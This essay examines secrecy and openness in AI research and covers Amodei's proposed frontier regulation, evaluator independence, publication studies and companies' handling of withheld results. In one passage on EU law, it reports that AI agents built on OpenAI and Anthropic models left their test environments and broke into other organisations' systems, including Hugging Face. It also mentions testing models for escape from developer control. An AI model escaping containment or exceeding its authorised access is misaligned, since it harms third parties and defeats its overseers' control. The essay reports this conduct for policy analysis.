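Much of the disagreement is about how many attackers a given publication would add and how quickly defenders could respond. Secrecy achieves very little if rivals or criminals would find the same method within weeks, but it could give defenders enough time to prepare if finding it would take years. The answers probably differ between a weakness in one chatbot and a general training method, so neither view is likely to be right about all of AI research.

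The two sides also make different guesses about how many of the papers companies withhold are hazardous. If nine in ten are useful and harmless, the public loses nine good papers for each hazard that withholding contains. If most are hazardous, advocates of openness are asking for something reckless. Outsiders can't count the withheld papers, but they can look at the reasons companies give, what former employees report, and which subjects disappear from the journals.

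Another unknown is whether outsiders need publication to find faults. A company could give selected researchers confidential access to a system and let them publish their conclusions without the details. Much of the case for publishing hazardous details disappears if these researchers find most of the faults a whole field would find, but not if companies choose friendly reviewers or restrict what they may say.

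Finally, Bostrom's argument that secrecy gives a careful leader time to stop can be checked against what leaders do. A company that withheld its methods, kept its lead and then delayed a system to make it safer would be evidence for the argument, while one that used its lead to launch earlier would be evidence against it.

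## The case for rules set outside both universities and companies

Advocates of openness and of secrecy mostly leave the decision to the researchers. A third view is that the researchers' employer matters less than whether an outsider can inspect the work and block it. The most detailed recent plan for this comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a company the plan would regulate. His critics count that against the plan.

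### Why self-judgement may not be enough

Professors and companies both judge their own work. A university's ethics board reviews experiments on people, but a professor usually needs no approval to train a model on public text. Peer reviewers see the paper only after the work is done. A company's safety staff can object before a release, but their managers can overrule them.

Competition makes it harder for companies to restrain themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom on safety. He also thinks competition can spread good practices. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then usually take more interest in it. Both effects are plausible, but a practice that spreads to four companies out of five still leaves the public exposed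 to the fifth. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, this is why Amodei now wants compulsory rules. Unlike a voluntary agreement, a law does not depend on every company's consent, although it still needs enforcement.

In September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they promised to monitor their systems and work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", but it did not say how the reviews should work. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no real enforcement by early December. That is too soon to show that the promises have failed, but nobody outside the companies can make them keep their promises.

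David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, thinks the leading companies do not need a law. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints a post in which he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they are the frontier, so they can slow down whenever they like. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model, so some voluntary slowing is possible, but how much a company can slow down depends on the size of its lead. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a company with so small a lead can stop for a few weeks but probably not for a year.

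Governments have often controlled risky research by attaching conditions to funding, as the US National Institutes of Health did with its guidelines on genetic engineering. A company that pays for its own computers has no grant to lose, so when companies build nearly all frontier models, funding conditions mainly affect researchers who are not building them.

### What Amodei's five elements would take from companies

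In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and instead outlines a five-element law that would apply only to frontier companies.

The first element is risk assessment. According to Diario TI, a company would have to assess a new frontier model's alignment (whether it pursues what its developers intend), monitoring and security when training begins, when internal use begins and at release. The company would also have to disclose serious incidents to the public and share sensitive material with evaluators or regulators, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile article that itemises the plan. The company would therefore have to look for dangers and report them, but it would still decide how to respond.

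Under compulsory testing and auditing, developers would no longer have the final say on release. Government agencies or government-licensed private testers would check whether a model could help with biological or computer attacks or escape its developers' control. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release. It could also block training and internal use, so a company could not avoid the rule by keeping the model to itself.

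Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee, so companies would lose control over who sees their unfinished work. Amodei takes the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Julie Andersen Hill, a bank regulation specialist at the University of Wyoming, pointed out a large difference to CNBC in September, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). Bank examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or force out its managers, while the evaluators in Amodei's first essay could only investigate and report. Hill thought they would resemble an internal compliance department if the company also chose them. The November plan partly answers this by giving the government power to act on what evaluators find. Hill also noted that bank supervisors have failed to prevent major collapses and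 that people often accuse them of being too close to the banks.

The fourth element is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. The company would no longer decide how soon to use its most capable model for AI research. This could be a considerable burden, since Anthropic's model Claude writes over 80% of the code that the company adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic currently imposes a 14-day wait on itself. During either wait, a company can still use its older models.

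Amodei's last element, which he calls pacing the frontier, would have an agency set capability thresholds and block any model that crossed one without meeting the matching safety requirements, even if it posed no imminent danger. He prefers this to a cap on computing power but proposes no thresholds. In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, objects that Amodei admits the necessary measures of capability are still in development. Until they exist, an agency cannot enforce this part of the law.

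The plan would therefore move much of the authority over release and pausing to the government, but leave publication almost unchanged. Companies would have to disclose dangers and incidents, but none of the five elements would make them publish a method, and the testers would even check how well companies protect their algorithmic secrets. The plan would do little for people who want frontier science to be as open as university science.

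Other critics think the plan is too weak. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, supports the risk reports and tests but doubts they will be effective, because a company that wanted to game a risk report probably could. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and another for its own use.

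### What the law requires now

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar publication rule for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that both states also require developers to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks.

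Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. An auditor can catch a company that breaks its own promises, which people reading its published framework usually cannot. But these state laws largely leave the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable and whether to train, use or release the model, and outsiders have very little power to block those decisions.

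The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would add some power to refuse. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo annual audits. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the government. That organisation would judge whether the framework is good enough, while an ordinary auditor checks only whether the company followed it. The bill would also allow emergency restrictions when a catastrophe is imminent. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by amuse, is the source for these details. Josh Gottheimer, another House Democrat, wants a government agency to review the most advanced models itself.

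The bill would override some state law. Amodei opposes that in most areas and wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Neither kind of law is likely to pass easily. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

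European law is broader, but it exempts some of the riskiest work that frontier companies do. The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and its preamble cites respect for the freedom of science. In 2026, agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web reported in October that when the European Commission asked both companies how they contain and test their models, some lawyers argued that the Act does not cover such testing because of the research exemption.

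The argument is that the Act's duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, so any earlier test counts as research, whoever conducts it. One reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real systems. The companies can answer that they meant to test in a simulation. It may also matter whether the model was already on the market. Whichever side is right, companies can invoke a research freedom that people associate with professors to protect themselves. Exempting research makes sense when an experiment affects few people outside the laboratory, but is much harder to justify when a test can damage other people's computers. Amodei's rules would apply before release, so they would cover this gap in the United States.

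### Who controls what evaluators publish

Outside inspection is of limited use to the public if the company can edit the results. In September 2026 Amodei said external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But on 13 October Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still asking for strict control on 5 October. By 8 October, according to one source, Anthropic's position seemed to have shifted in talks with some evaluators.

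The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A company has a legitimate interest in its secrets, but those secrets sometimes show whether a model is dangerous. How a company trains a model to refuse harmful requests, for instance, could be useful to both competitors and evaluators.

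Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides establish a working relationship. OpenAI said that it does not seek approval over the full text, that it redacts confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. A contract that Reuters saw can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. OpenAI's answer is compatible with that contract, but what evaluators can publish then depends heavily on what the company calls confidential. Anthropic acknowledges that it holds approval rights over new evaluators, who have the least standing to resist.

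In September, more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking that evaluators have, at minimum, independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. In effect, they want evaluators inside a company to have the publication rights of a university professor, which the company denies to its own scientists.

A company can influence evaluators without threatening to retaliate, as the investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the evaluators changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments.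 They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote and redacted. Evaluators with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about whether companies will invite them.

### Regulatory capture

Sacks's main objection is regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. He argues that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while small developers cannot. If assessments and audits cost $10 million a year, they would take 0.02% of revenue at a company with revenue of $50 billion, 2% at one at New York's threshold of $500 million, and 50% at a start-up with $20 million. Whether a law protects incumbents therefore depends heavily on which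 developers it covers.

Amodei says that the regulation Anthropic supports falls entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. Sacks replies that Anthropic's lobbyists have circulated a draft bill from the company in Congress that sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^25 training calculations. California and New York use 10^26. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he puts today's leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times the bill's threshold. He adds that a start-up that only adapts an open-weight model above the threshold would presumably have to meet the same requirements.

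If Sacks describes the draft correctly, it has a serious flaw, but Congress could fix it by raising the threshold or adding a revenue test like New York's. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sacks says some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. A higher threshold could exempt smaller models, though, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about these, since people can download and alter them until few safeguards remain.

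The five elements also differ in whom they favour. Assessments and audits are the kind of fixed cost that Sacks describes. The speed limit would apply only to a company whose new model is significantly more capable than before, so it would mainly affect the leaders and give followers time to catch up. A leading company that worries about being overtaken might still welcome the limit, because it would slow its closest rivals too.

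Capture can also happen through the evaluators. Sacks says that METR, which Amodei named as a possible evaluator, is too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. An earlier Anthropic framework, as described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, addresses part of this problem. It would bar evaluators from having financial ties to the developer and use a rating and assignment system to keep companies from shopping for the most lenient evaluator. Personal ties are harder to exclude in a field where most experts know each other. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, government evaluators could be faster and more independent than a new private evaluation industry.

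Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which lets people who suffer harm sue the company responsible. Amodei would also keep liability, and says that complying with the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. They disagree about whether liability is enough. It gives a company a strong reason to avoid harms that a court can trace to its product and that it can afford to pay for. It gives too little reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt the company, because the company cannot lose more than it has, however great the damage.

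### Delay and political control

Sacks also expects outside approval to be slow. He calls it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. In Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he warns that drug and aviation regulators take years to approve new products and that China would not wait. The backlog depends on how long each review takes. If five companies each submit six models a year, 60-day reviews would leave about five models under review at any time, which a well-staffed agency could manage. Two-year reviews would leave 60, and most would be obsolete before they were approved.

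A deadline would prevent the queue but could allow models to be released before they have been fully evaluated. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed framework that would let developers release a model if the government's evaluators did not finish in time. An agency with too few staff would approve models by default under such a rule, and block them by default if there were no deadline. Either way, the rule can work only as well as the agency's staff and tools allow.

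Competition with China is a more serious problem for a speed limit than for an audit. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day wait would use up half of a six-month lead if research stopped completely. Research would continue because the company would still have its older models, but the wait would recur with each major advance. To address this, Amodei proposes combining the rules with tighter export controls on advanced chips, so the case for his speed limit depends partly on how well those controls work.

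Some critics object to government control itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) warns that an international scheme would let foreign governments restrict what AI systems may say. An agency that can block dangerous models can also block or approve models based on whether their developers have offended the president.

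Advocates of outside rules can reduce this danger by limiting the grounds for refusal to specific harms and letting companies appeal to a court. The FRONTIER Act provides for limited judicial review of emergency orders. The outsiders also need not be national officials, since Cambridge, Massachusetts, once gave a board of citizens a say over genetic research. But Amodei's last element is hard to limit to specific harms, because it would let an agency block a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its capabilities before anyone had shown an imminent danger. Its supporters have to argue that the benefits justify restricting what scientists may build.

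### Small university groups

Most university groups would fall below any of these thresholds, and a revenue test aimed at companies would exclude them. The rules are more likely to affect them indirectly, because developers who faced the rules might release fewer open models, leaving academics with less to study. If the rules covered anyone who adapts a large open-weight model, as Sacks fears, they would also apply to a doctoral student who retrains one to study its faults, and a university department has no compliance staff to help.

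The argument for outside rules is that a researcher's employer should not matter, so it would be inconsistent for Congress to exempt universities by name. A university that rented enough computers to train a frontier model would create the same risks as a company. Exempting all small-scale research would fit the argument better, and would help a two-person start-up as much as a professor.

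## Do companies withhold research, and why?

Rules like Amodei's would not make companies publish their methods, so public access to frontier research depends mainly on what companies choose to share. Outsiders cannot count the papers a company has blocked, but economists can compare how much researchers publish before and after they leave universities for companies.

### What researchers publish after they move

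Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the papers of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to Census Bureau employment records. They compared people who left a university permanently for industry with people of the same age and field who moved between universities in the same year. This is fairer than comparing them with people who stayed, because both groups were willing to change jobs. Before the move, the two groups' output followed similar trends. Three years after it, those who went to industry wrote about 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents, relative to those who moved between universities.

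At that rate, somebody who would have written three papers a year writes about one. The increase in patents is smaller than it sounds because it starts from a low base. The chance of obtaining at least one patent in a given year rose by six percentage points. Patents also disclose research, since an inventor has to describe the invention in public to gain the right to stop others from using it. Outsiders can therefore learn from patented work even if they cannot freely build on it. Neither the paper count nor the patent count includes methods that a company keeps as trade secrets.

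Around 2000, industry employed 48% of these researchers and produced 27% of the papers. By 2019 it employed 68% and produced 32%. Those shares imply that the average university researcher wrote about 2.5 times as many papers as the average industry researcher at the start, and about 4.5 times as many at the end. "Industry" here means every employer outside higher education, including hospitals, so the gap for technology companies alone may differ.

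*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compares researchers who joined Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM with those who took tenure-track posts, which are university jobs that can become permanent. Its data cover about 150,000 researchers, identified by matching authors from 89 computer science conferences with their online CVs. Five years after the move, those at the firms published 57% fewer papers a year relative to those on the tenure track. Their AI papers fell by 46%, and their other computer science papers by 65%.

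Miserocchi and colleagues estimate from this difference that about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer science papers are missing each year. They treat the figures with caution. Researchers hoping to attract an employer may publish more than usual just before a move, which would exaggerate the drop afterwards. But the people who joined the firms had been publishing at a quickly rising rate, and if that rise would have continued at a university, the estimate is too low. Another reason for caution is that universities have a limited number of posts. If a Google recruit had taken one, the person who now holds it and writes papers there might have had to go elsewhere.

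The firms' recruits also became ten percentage points less likely to publish anything that other researchers cited, but relatively more likely to write an AI paper in the top tenth by citations. The public therefore loses many ordinary papers and gains a few important ones. Some of the largest losses were in robotics and security, where independent researchers might otherwise have checked whether commercial products were safe.

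Neither study shows that companies blocked all these papers. Akcigit and colleagues examined moves between 2004 and 2018. Miserocchi and colleagues followed each person for five years after a move, using data that end in 2023, so these moves also took place by 2018. Companies published quite freely in that period. In 2017, for example, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A large part of the drop must come from people who switched from publishable research to building products.

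Among the branches of AI, publication fell least in language processing, which later became the most profitable. This also suggests that firms were not mainly hiding their most valuable ideas at that time. Miserocchi and colleagues suspect that publication there held up because firms had the computers and data to do this work better than universities. These figures are a good measure of how much publishing universities lose when researchers leave, but they are little help in judging how secretive companies have become since ChatGPT.

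### Start-ups with no papers

Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* describes a July 2026 study in which Stanford professor John Ioannidis and two colleagues examined 317 AI companies valued at over $1 billion. They counted only papers that a company had led, and 166 of the companies had none. In 2025, the 317 companies together led 950 of the world's 919,486 AI papers, or about 0.1%.

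Sixteen companies wrote about 60% of the group's papers and received 92% of its citations. OpenAI alone received 39% of the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more papers. Of the company authors the researchers identified, 38% also had a post at a university or research institute, so even the little these companies publish depends partly on people who still work in academia.

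These figures make companies look more secretive than they are. The sample includes only start-ups, so it leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta, which write many of the industry's papers. Their output helps explain why industry produced 11.5% of AI publications in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Counting papers also misses the technical reports and blog posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic announce much of their work. Ioannidis and his colleagues acknowledge that they could not count research that circulates only inside a company. Many of the 166 start-ups may also have no research to withhold, since a company can reach a billion-dollar valuation by building an application on someone else's model.

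Investors and customers cannot easily tell whether a company that does not publish is keeping its research secret or has none to publish. Ioannidis made this point about Theranos, a blood-testing company that reached a valuation of $9 billion without a peer-reviewed paper to support its technology, which turned out to be fraudulent. AI investors do not seem to worry about this, since the correlation between a company's valuation and its number of papers was 0.017, effectively zero. If investors do not reward publication, a start-up needs another reason to publish, such as recruitment.

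### Why the published papers look open

The papers that companies do publish are about as open as academic ones. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) covers 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. A language model checked each experimental paper for seven things that help others repeat the work, including open code, open data and a description of the hardware. The share of papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%.

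The study compared how often academic papers and papers with an industry author included each of the seven items, at each conference in each year. Industry papers were ahead in 200 of the 378 comparisons, academic papers were ahead in 177, and one was a tie, which is close to the even split expected by chance. But academic papers were usually ahead until 2017, and industry papers have usually been ahead since.

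The comparison is limited because a paper counts as an industry paper if even one author works for a company, so many industry papers are joint work with universities. The model also detected only whether a paper mentioned open code, not whether the code was complete or worked. This matters because sharing code makes results much easier to reproduce. Coakley and colleagues cite a small earlier study in which researchers reproduced six of seven papers that shared code and data, but only five of 15 that shared data alone.

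A study of published papers can find that companies document their research well even if they withhold much of it, because the study cannot include unpublished work. Suppose that a university and a company each finish 100 projects. The university publishes 90 papers and includes code with two thirds of them, or 60. The company publishes 40 and includes code with three quarters, or 30. The company's papers would count as better documented under Coakley and colleagues' method, even though the company shared code for only half as many projects.

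Coakley and colleagues offer much the same explanation. Industry's share of papers at these conferences has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. They suggest that the papers companies still publish may be essentially academic research by people who kept their academic habits, or work whose code no longer gives the company an edge. The fall is weaker evidence of secrecy than it looks, because the number of conference papers has grown so fast that companies could publish as much as ever and still have a smaller share.

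A company can also publish a thorough paper about an experiment while disclosing little about its products. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and several other universities, scores companies on what they reveal about their main models, such as the training data, the computing power and the effects on users. In the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues gave 13 companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the researchers changed some criteria and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, though IBM is not competing to build the most capable model.

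### What each motive would predict

Across several cases, withholding research for safety and withholding it for competitive advantage should differ in which papers a company holds back, how long it does so, and who decides.

| | Withholding for safety | Withholding for advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Which papers | Those that would help attackers more than defenders, even if rivals have no use for them | Those that rivals could use, or that make the company's product look bad |
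| For how long | Until defenders have a remedy, which varies from case to case | Until rivals catch up or the product is on sale |
| Who decides | People who understand the danger, often after consulting those at risk | Managers responsible for products and strategy |

Companies often cite both security and commercial interests when they withhold research. In an account of how far AI is speeding up its own research, OpenAI promised to remain transparent while balancing the need to protect "security and proprietary information". Both reasons can apply to the same finding. For example, a method that made a model much better at finding software flaws would be worth money to a rival and useful to a criminal. A company's motives are therefore easiest to infer from how it handles findings that are dangerous but have little commercial value, or valuable but harmless.

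Some delays have nothing to do with either motive. Scientists at both companies and universities sometimes doubt a result and want to recheck it, or never find the time to write it up.

### DeepMind's six-month delay

In April 2025 the Financial Times, which interviewed seven current and former research scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). Researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper should be published. Former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to publish innovations that competitors could use, or results that made Google's model Gemini look worse than its rivals.

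Google DeepMind replied that it had always been committed to advancing AI research, and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company said that the changes would help researchers frustrated by working on papers that DeepMind would not approve, for strategic or competitive reasons, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

Competitive advantage explains this policy much better than safety does. The policy delays every strategically valuable paper by the same six months, whereas a safety delay would depend on how long defenders needed. Six months is also about as long as a lead lasts, by Amodei's estimate of the gaps between American companies. Even the person defending the policy called the reasons for refusing papers strategic or competitive.

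Withholding unflattering results is even harder to explain as a safety measure. If Gemini is less safe than a competing model, its users have good reason to want to know. A company that suppresses such a finding puts its sales ahead of its users' interests, much as drug companies have done by not publishing disappointing trials.

One employee also said that DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might look like a hostile act. The person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security weaknesses, and said it regularly publishes them after giving the affected company a chance to fix the problem. If so, DeepMind delays some papers until a problem is fixed, as the safety explanation predicts, and others until a set date.

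The Financial Times relied on unnamed people, some of whom had left DeepMind and may have been unhappy with it, so their account of how often the company refuses papers may be one-sided. But DeepMind's reply did not dispute the embargo. An embargo is a fairly mild form of secrecy, because it denies rivals most of the commercial benefit of reading a paper early but still lets other scientists examine it eventually.

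One current researcher told the newspaper that they could not imagine DeepMind publishing the transformer today. After Google published the idea, OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. Even a company that is not unusually selfish might conclude from this that publishing research can help its competitors.

### OpenAI's mathematical results

OpenAI spent much of 2026 publishing mathematics produced by models it had not released. In May it published a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company came across the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model. It then published what it called a selection of ten further results. On 8 September it released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid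 motion, and on 6 October it put 722 manuscripts online in one night.

A theorem about fluids is of little use to an attacker and does not show a competitor how to build the model that proved it, so both explanations predict that OpenAI would publish the theorems. The advantage explanation also predicts that OpenAI would not reveal how it got them, and it largely didn't. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* reports that OpenAI did not disclose the model's name or the prompts (the instructions people gave it), although its own mathematical advisers had recommended disclosing both. OpenAI could argue that detailed prompts would help people misuse a powerful model, but that would not explain why it withheld the name.

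Competition seems to have made OpenAI publish sooner. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes mathematics as an unusual form of marketing for both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI says it set its best model to work on the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that include Navier-Stokes, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of them. It then spent millions of dollars on computing. Competition can lead a company to publish an impressive result quickly while hiding its method.

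Releasing the results so quickly caused problems. OpenAI had translated only about 300 of the October results into a form that a computer can check. Researchers found explanations that made no sense and results that other people had already proved, and OpenAI had to correct or withdraw several manuscripts. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called the release a demonstration of power rather than scholarship. But OpenAI published a record of its corrections, and outsiders could find the mistakes only because they had the manuscripts.

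OpenAI announced three discoveries on 26 October and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, handled each one differently. It simply published the mathematics. For the computer science result, it published the model's output and asked outside experts to write explanations. It gave the physics to another outside group and let that group decide when to release it. OpenAI called these experts shepherds. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics* lists the physics group as David Gross, who led it, Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

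The physics group received a 1,147-page proof that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the physicists wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before they released it. They released it after about a month and what they called a good deal of controversy.

The academics who held the proof wanted to check it first, as a journal's reviewers do while a manuscript is still confidential. This delay fits neither column of the table, because the proof was not dangerous and the academics had no product to sell. But unlike a journal, which normally waits for its reviewers to finish before announcing a result, OpenAI announced this one on the first day. For a month, readers had the company's description of the work but could not test it.

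Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argued in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that this suited OpenAI very well. The company had described part of the material as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces. Woit objected that the construction had no Higgs field, an essential part of that theory, which he could do only after the release. He also called the episode a publicity stunt, but readers cannot determine OpenAI's motives from the manuscript.

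Publishing the Navier-Stokes proof allowed outside researchers to check it. OpenAI released the written proof together with a version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the two did not match. Hansen thinks that the Lean version does solve the problem, so the model may have found two different proofs. The mismatch matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written one.

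TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company should not hold back major scientific discoveries, but that when an interviewer asked whether it had more unpublished breakthroughs, he answered, "We do. Of course." The two remarks can be reconciled, because a model can produce proofs faster than people can check them, which makes a backlog unavoidable. But OpenAI alone decides what to release and when, so outsiders can't tell whether a result is delayed because a mathematician still has to read it or because the company wants a better moment to announce it.

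OpenAI's advisers objected more to the company keeping its model secret than to it keeping results secret. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that they had advised AI companies not to test advanced mathematical problems on internal models, because this would create a two-tier system in which the companies get ahead of everyone else. Publishing every proof would not solve this problem, because other mathematicians would still lack the model that produced the proofs. The traditional norm of sharing findings developed when a mathematician who read a proof could usually go on to produce the next one.

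### Researchers who stop sharing

University researchers may become more secretive in response. After OpenAI published its Navier-Stokes solution, an academic who was working with an Anthropic researcher suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said some of his colleagues feared they had unknowingly contributed to the company's results by using AI tools. He thought they might now avoid those tools and talk less openly about their research.

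Physicists have similar worries. In *Getting Access*, Woit writes that an invitation-only workshop in November reserved some discussions for academics. Many participants believed that people connected with the AI companies would take their ideas and develop them with computers and models that nobody else could use. Woit is a severe critic of OpenAI, and his account is second-hand, but the fear is reasonable even if no company has ever stolen an idea. Half-formed ideas used to be safe to discuss because a listener needed months to develop them, but a company with a strong enough model might now need only a day.

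These professors are also withholding research for advantage, though they stand to lose credit rather than sales. This suggests that academic openness depended partly on rough equality between competitors, and not only on researchers' belief in sharing. If so, secrecy in companies could also reduce publication in universities, and comparisons of people who changed jobs would not detect this effect.

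### Weaknesses in encryption

The clearest documented case of withholding research for safety involves OpenAI and Anthropic, which also competed to publish mathematics. In December 2026 they announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and were consulting it on what to disclose and when. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

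OpenAI had apparently become cautious some weeks earlier. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* repeats a report by The Information that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told staff in a message not to give the models mathematical problems whose answers could break encryption. He warned that a breakthrough might "melt the internet". The company continued some of this research but limited it to people who needed to know. OpenAI did not confirm the message, although the December statement is consistent with it.

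This is good evidence because the two rival companies gave something up when they issued a joint statement without the details. Both had used famous mathematical problems to advertise their models, and breaking widely used encryption would have been a more startling advertisement than most of those. If they had cared only about attention and priority, they would have raced to publish, as they did with the Millennium Prize problems.

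The companies also seem to have sorted their results by danger. Anthropic published four theoretical papers on lattice cryptography, which is encryption based on problems about regular grids of points, because it judged that they had no practical consequences for today's security systems. The withheld weaknesses are unrelated to those papers and affect encryption that is in use. The companies evidently drew the line in different places, since Chen had told OpenAI's staff to avoid subjects that included lattice cryptography.

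The companies' handling of the findings also fits the safety explanation. They warned people who could act on the information, and urged everyone to move to "post-quantum" encryption standards, which rely on different mathematics. They are also spending money to replace their own systems quickly. Above all, they did not make the decision entirely alone. The government knew about the findings, referred to them in its own announcement on 2 December, and called for a faster move to the new standards. Readers therefore have some reason besides the companies' word to believe the claim.

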